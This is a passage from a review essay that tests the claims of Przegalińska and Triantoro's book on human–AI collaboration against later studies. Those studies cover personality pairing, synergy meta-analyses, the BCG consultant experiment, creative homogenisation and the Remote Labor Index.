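The pilot probably isn't independent of the chewing-gum experiment either. Both used the same four marketing tasks and the same three judges from Poland and the United States, and the judges' agreement is 0.464 in both. Two separate sets of ratings would be unlikely to match to three decimal places. Neither the draft nor the pilot article mentions shared data, but the 62 people were probably among the 94. If so, the pilot doesn't separately confirm that the chatbot helped.

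Ju and Aral (2025) have since run a much larger test of whether personality matters. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, they had 1,258 people make advertisements with an AI randomly prompted to act, for instance, more or less agreeable. They corrected for the 25 possible pairings of a human trait with an AI trait. The largest effect was a fall in quality of 0.39 standard deviations when extraverted people worked with a conscientious AI.

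Kovbasiuk and colleagues had suggested giving agreeable users friendly chatbots and conscientious users reliable ones. Ju and Aral's results partly support the suggestion for conscientious users, who made better advertisements with a conscientious AI. The suggestion for agreeable users looks more doubtful, because they wrote worse text with an extraverted AI. In the three worst pairings, the AI also challenged people slightly less, so a friendlier assistant may be less useful.

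Ju and Aral also address more directly the original question of who accepts an AI assistant. Agreeable and conscientious people rated their teamwork with the AI higher, which is consistent with the 2022 proposal. But agreeable people may rate any partner generously, and most of these ratings came from people who did not yet know for certain that their partner was a machine.

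## Do people and AI work better together than apart?

On average, people do better with AI than without it. But when researchers also test the AI on its own, the pair tends to do worse than the better of the two alone. The book's empirical claim therefore holds up well if it means that AI augments people's performance, but poorly if it means that the pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone, although some experiments have found such synergy.

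### Two reviews, two years apart

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems made classifications or predictions rather than generating text or images. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

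The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people were better, the pair beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain why the pair did well on birds and badly on hotel reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Przegalińska and Triantoro recommend this arrangement, but it seems to make results worse when the AI is better at the task.

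Creative tasks looked more promising. The pair lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options but gained 0.19 when they created something. The difference was statistically significant, though the gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a picture or a report needs some inspiration and a lot of routine work, which people and AI can divide. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then picked an answer.

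In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier review for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in that review.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

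The second row is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a score for the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline also slightly overstates the baseline. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

In the update, synergy was greater in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This division of labour is closer to what the book calls parallel collaboration than to the continuous back-and-forth it calls synergic. The link is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways too.

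### What a score for the AI alone would change

The authors' marketing experiment, in which people averaged 2.25 alone and 3.27 with the chatbot, shows how much can hang on the missing comparison. The scores below for the chatbot alone are hypothetical:

- **If the chatbot alone scored 3.0,** the pair beat it by 0.27 points, and the result is synergy.
- **If the chatbot alone scored 3.5,** the person lowered the result by 0.23 points, and an employer who cared only about quality would do better to leave the person out.

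The gain over people working alone is 1.02 points in both cases.

Even researchers who study synergy don't always use the word to mean that a pair outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improve by 16 to 24 percentage points when they work with AI, but it measures this "synergy" against people alone, so most of it is evidence of augmentation. People gained even from a weak model that scored below the typical person, so in that case the pair probably did outperform both.

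They also gained on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they must have been doing more than copying its answers. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. This gives some support to Przegalińska and Triantoro's preference for dialogue, though the datasets may differ in more than the style of interaction.

### Creative work since the book

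*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, found almost no difference in creative performance between people alone and AI alone, while people with AI beat people without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Together these results are only a hint of synergy, because the two averages come from different sets of studies.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compares 1,212 solutions to three open-ended problems. Pairs of AI agents beat pairs of people on all three, and a single AI beat the human pairs on two. None of the four groups combined a person with an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have improved the AI's work. It does show that an AI can get some of the benefit of having a partner by working with another AI.

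Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, tested mixed groups on a word-guessing game that leaves room for imagination but has an objective score. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI, which is synergy in the strict sense. To check whether any kind of variety would help as much, the researchers also combined different AI systems, and got some of the benefit but not all of it. The result may not carry over to writing an advertisement, where there is no hidden right answer.

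Synergy can occur in decisions as well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. This is better evidence for complementary strengths than any example in Chapter 1. But the researchers pooled separate diagnoses rather than having doctors discuss cases with a chatbot and make the final decision.

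### What the consultants did with GPT-4

Przegalińska and Triantoro's figure of 40% comes from a LinkedIn post about an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues reported the experiment in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which *Organization Science* published in 2026.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, including brainstorming, analysis and persuasive writing. According to the working paper, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher in quality. The book's number is therefore roughly right for quality on these tasks, but wrong for how people with GPT-4 perform in general.

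The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing wrong answer. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, and those with it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. AI users who had received a short introduction to prompting did worse than those who had not.

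AI did not even improve people's performance on the second problem. They were better at it than GPT-4, so by the average pattern in the 2024 review they should have gained from using it. Instead, many seem to have believed a persuasive wrong answer. This fits the book's warnings about blind reliance, but it casts doubt on the idea that learning to prompt makes a worker safe with AI. The consultants had only a short introduction to prompting, though, and a proper course might have taught them when to ignore the AI.

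Many of the same researchers later ran an experiment at Procter & Gamble, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2025). In it, 776 participants from the company worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37 and pairs with AI by 0.39.

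A manager could read this as a reason to give everyone AI, or to give it to half of them and lay off the rest. On average, the second person added almost nothing once the first had AI. But pairs with AI were more likely to come up with the very best ideas, which may matter more to a company that launches only a few products. *The Cybernetic Teammate* is strong evidence that AI can take over part of what a colleague contributes. It also makes the smaller research teams that Przegalińska and Triantoro expect seem plausible.

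### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known test of Przegalińska and Triantoro's fear that AI could make art uniform. About 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a story seemed publishable. But stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them.

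This is homogenisation, in which different people's work becomes more alike even where each piece improves. Each writer has good reason to accept the help, but readers get a less varied choice of stories. A meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues found the same trade-off: AI raised creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations but reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86.

Other experiments did not find this loss of variety. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people examples of earlier ideas, some of them from ChatGPT. People who saw many AI examples had ideas that were no more creative individually but more varied as a group.

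In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) changed Doshi and Hauser's design by having the AI produce plots as ten characters with different cultural backgrounds and tastes. Stories based on these plots were as varied as stories people wrote without AI.

Homogenisation therefore seems to come from giving many people similar suggestions, and it can be avoided. But most chatbot users ask one of a few popular models much the same question as everybody else, rather than getting one of ten carefully varied characters, so I expect the loss of variety in ordinary use to look more like Doshi and Hauser's result. Keeping the final decision doesn't prevent this loss, since the writers in their experiment decided for themselves what to put in their stories.

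### Whole projects without a person

"Converging Minds" predicts that AI will mostly support workers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests that prediction in a different way. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent receives the brief and the files and has to return finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version.

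Working without human help, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The first result alone could have led a reader to underestimate how soon AI would be able to do a large share of freelancers' projects.

The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which are a large part of many jobs. The remaining 59% of projects also matter, because somebody has to identify the unusable results before they reach a customer. Since no freelancers used the same model on the same projects, we can't tell from the index whether a person with AI would have done better than the AI alone.

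It also cannot show how many people will lose work. In *Is artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to the labour market?* (Badora, 2026), a Polish survey report, 2.2% of respondents said in May 2026 that they had lost their job or had less work because of AI. The survey came before the November result, and people may not know why a client stopped giving them work. Still, 2.2% is small given what the models could already do.

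Even a score of 100% would show only that a client could get the work without a freelancer, not whether replacing the freelancer is desirable, who should receive the savings, or what the freelancer would do instead.

### What the authors say now

Przegalińska never ruled out AI replacing some people. In *Człowiek a autonomiczne technologie*, published the year before the book, Modliński and Przegalińska-Skierkowska (2023) expected robots to take over burdensome work in the coming years. In an undated interview with Straight Arrow News (*AI is coming for 300 million jobs. Is the future work optional?*), she describes collaborative AI as the book does, as AI that "does not do the job instead of you", and wants people to remain the main decision-makers.

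Her recent comments on careers put more weight on adapting. The headline of naTemat's *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI*, a Polish news article from August 2026, quotes her as saying that being irreplaceable is a losing strategy. This sounds bleaker than the book, but it fits the "human unicorn", who gets ahead by learning new systems rather than guarding one skill.

Two months earlier, in naTemat's *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?*, she argued against choosing a career only out of fear of AI. In her view, people who go into carpentry or metalwork should do so because it interests them, and should consider what work means in everyday life. This is close to the premise about values that the book's recommendation needs.

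She seems to have become more practical about lost skills. Cieśla (2026), in *Czy AI oducza nas myśleć?*, summarises a podcast in which Przegalińska says that universities are increasingly turning to oral exams because they can't be sure who wrote an essay. Oral exams are compatible with the book's expectation that schools would accept ChatGPT, but using them implies that some learning has to take place, or at least be demonstrated, without AI.

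Cieśla also describes a problem for the book's advice to check AI output. Tools can now identify fake videos fairly accurately, but most viewers lack the time or interest to use them, or don't think to. People may not check a chatbot's summary either.

Triantoro is a contributing expert on the Quinnipiac University Poll's national survey *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, the share was 81%. Young people also know AI tools best, and in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* Triantoro says that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions".

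That finding is uncomfortable for a book in which fluent users of AI are the workers of the future. However, it reflects what people expect, not actual job losses, and people worried less about their own jobs. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports that only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete.

The pair's joint research has also moved towards the harm a badly designed AI partner can do. Quinnipiac University's list of Triantoro's work includes a 2026 Harvard Business Review article with Przegalińska and others, "Does Your AI Have a Personality Problem?", and a talk called "Toxic by Design", on how an AI's personality affects people's thinking, emotions and work. In 2025 the two gave talks on "The AI CEO". Studying an AI in charge doesn't mean recommending one, but that role goes well beyond the assistant in their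 2022 proposal, and it is where their rule about the final decision would matter most.
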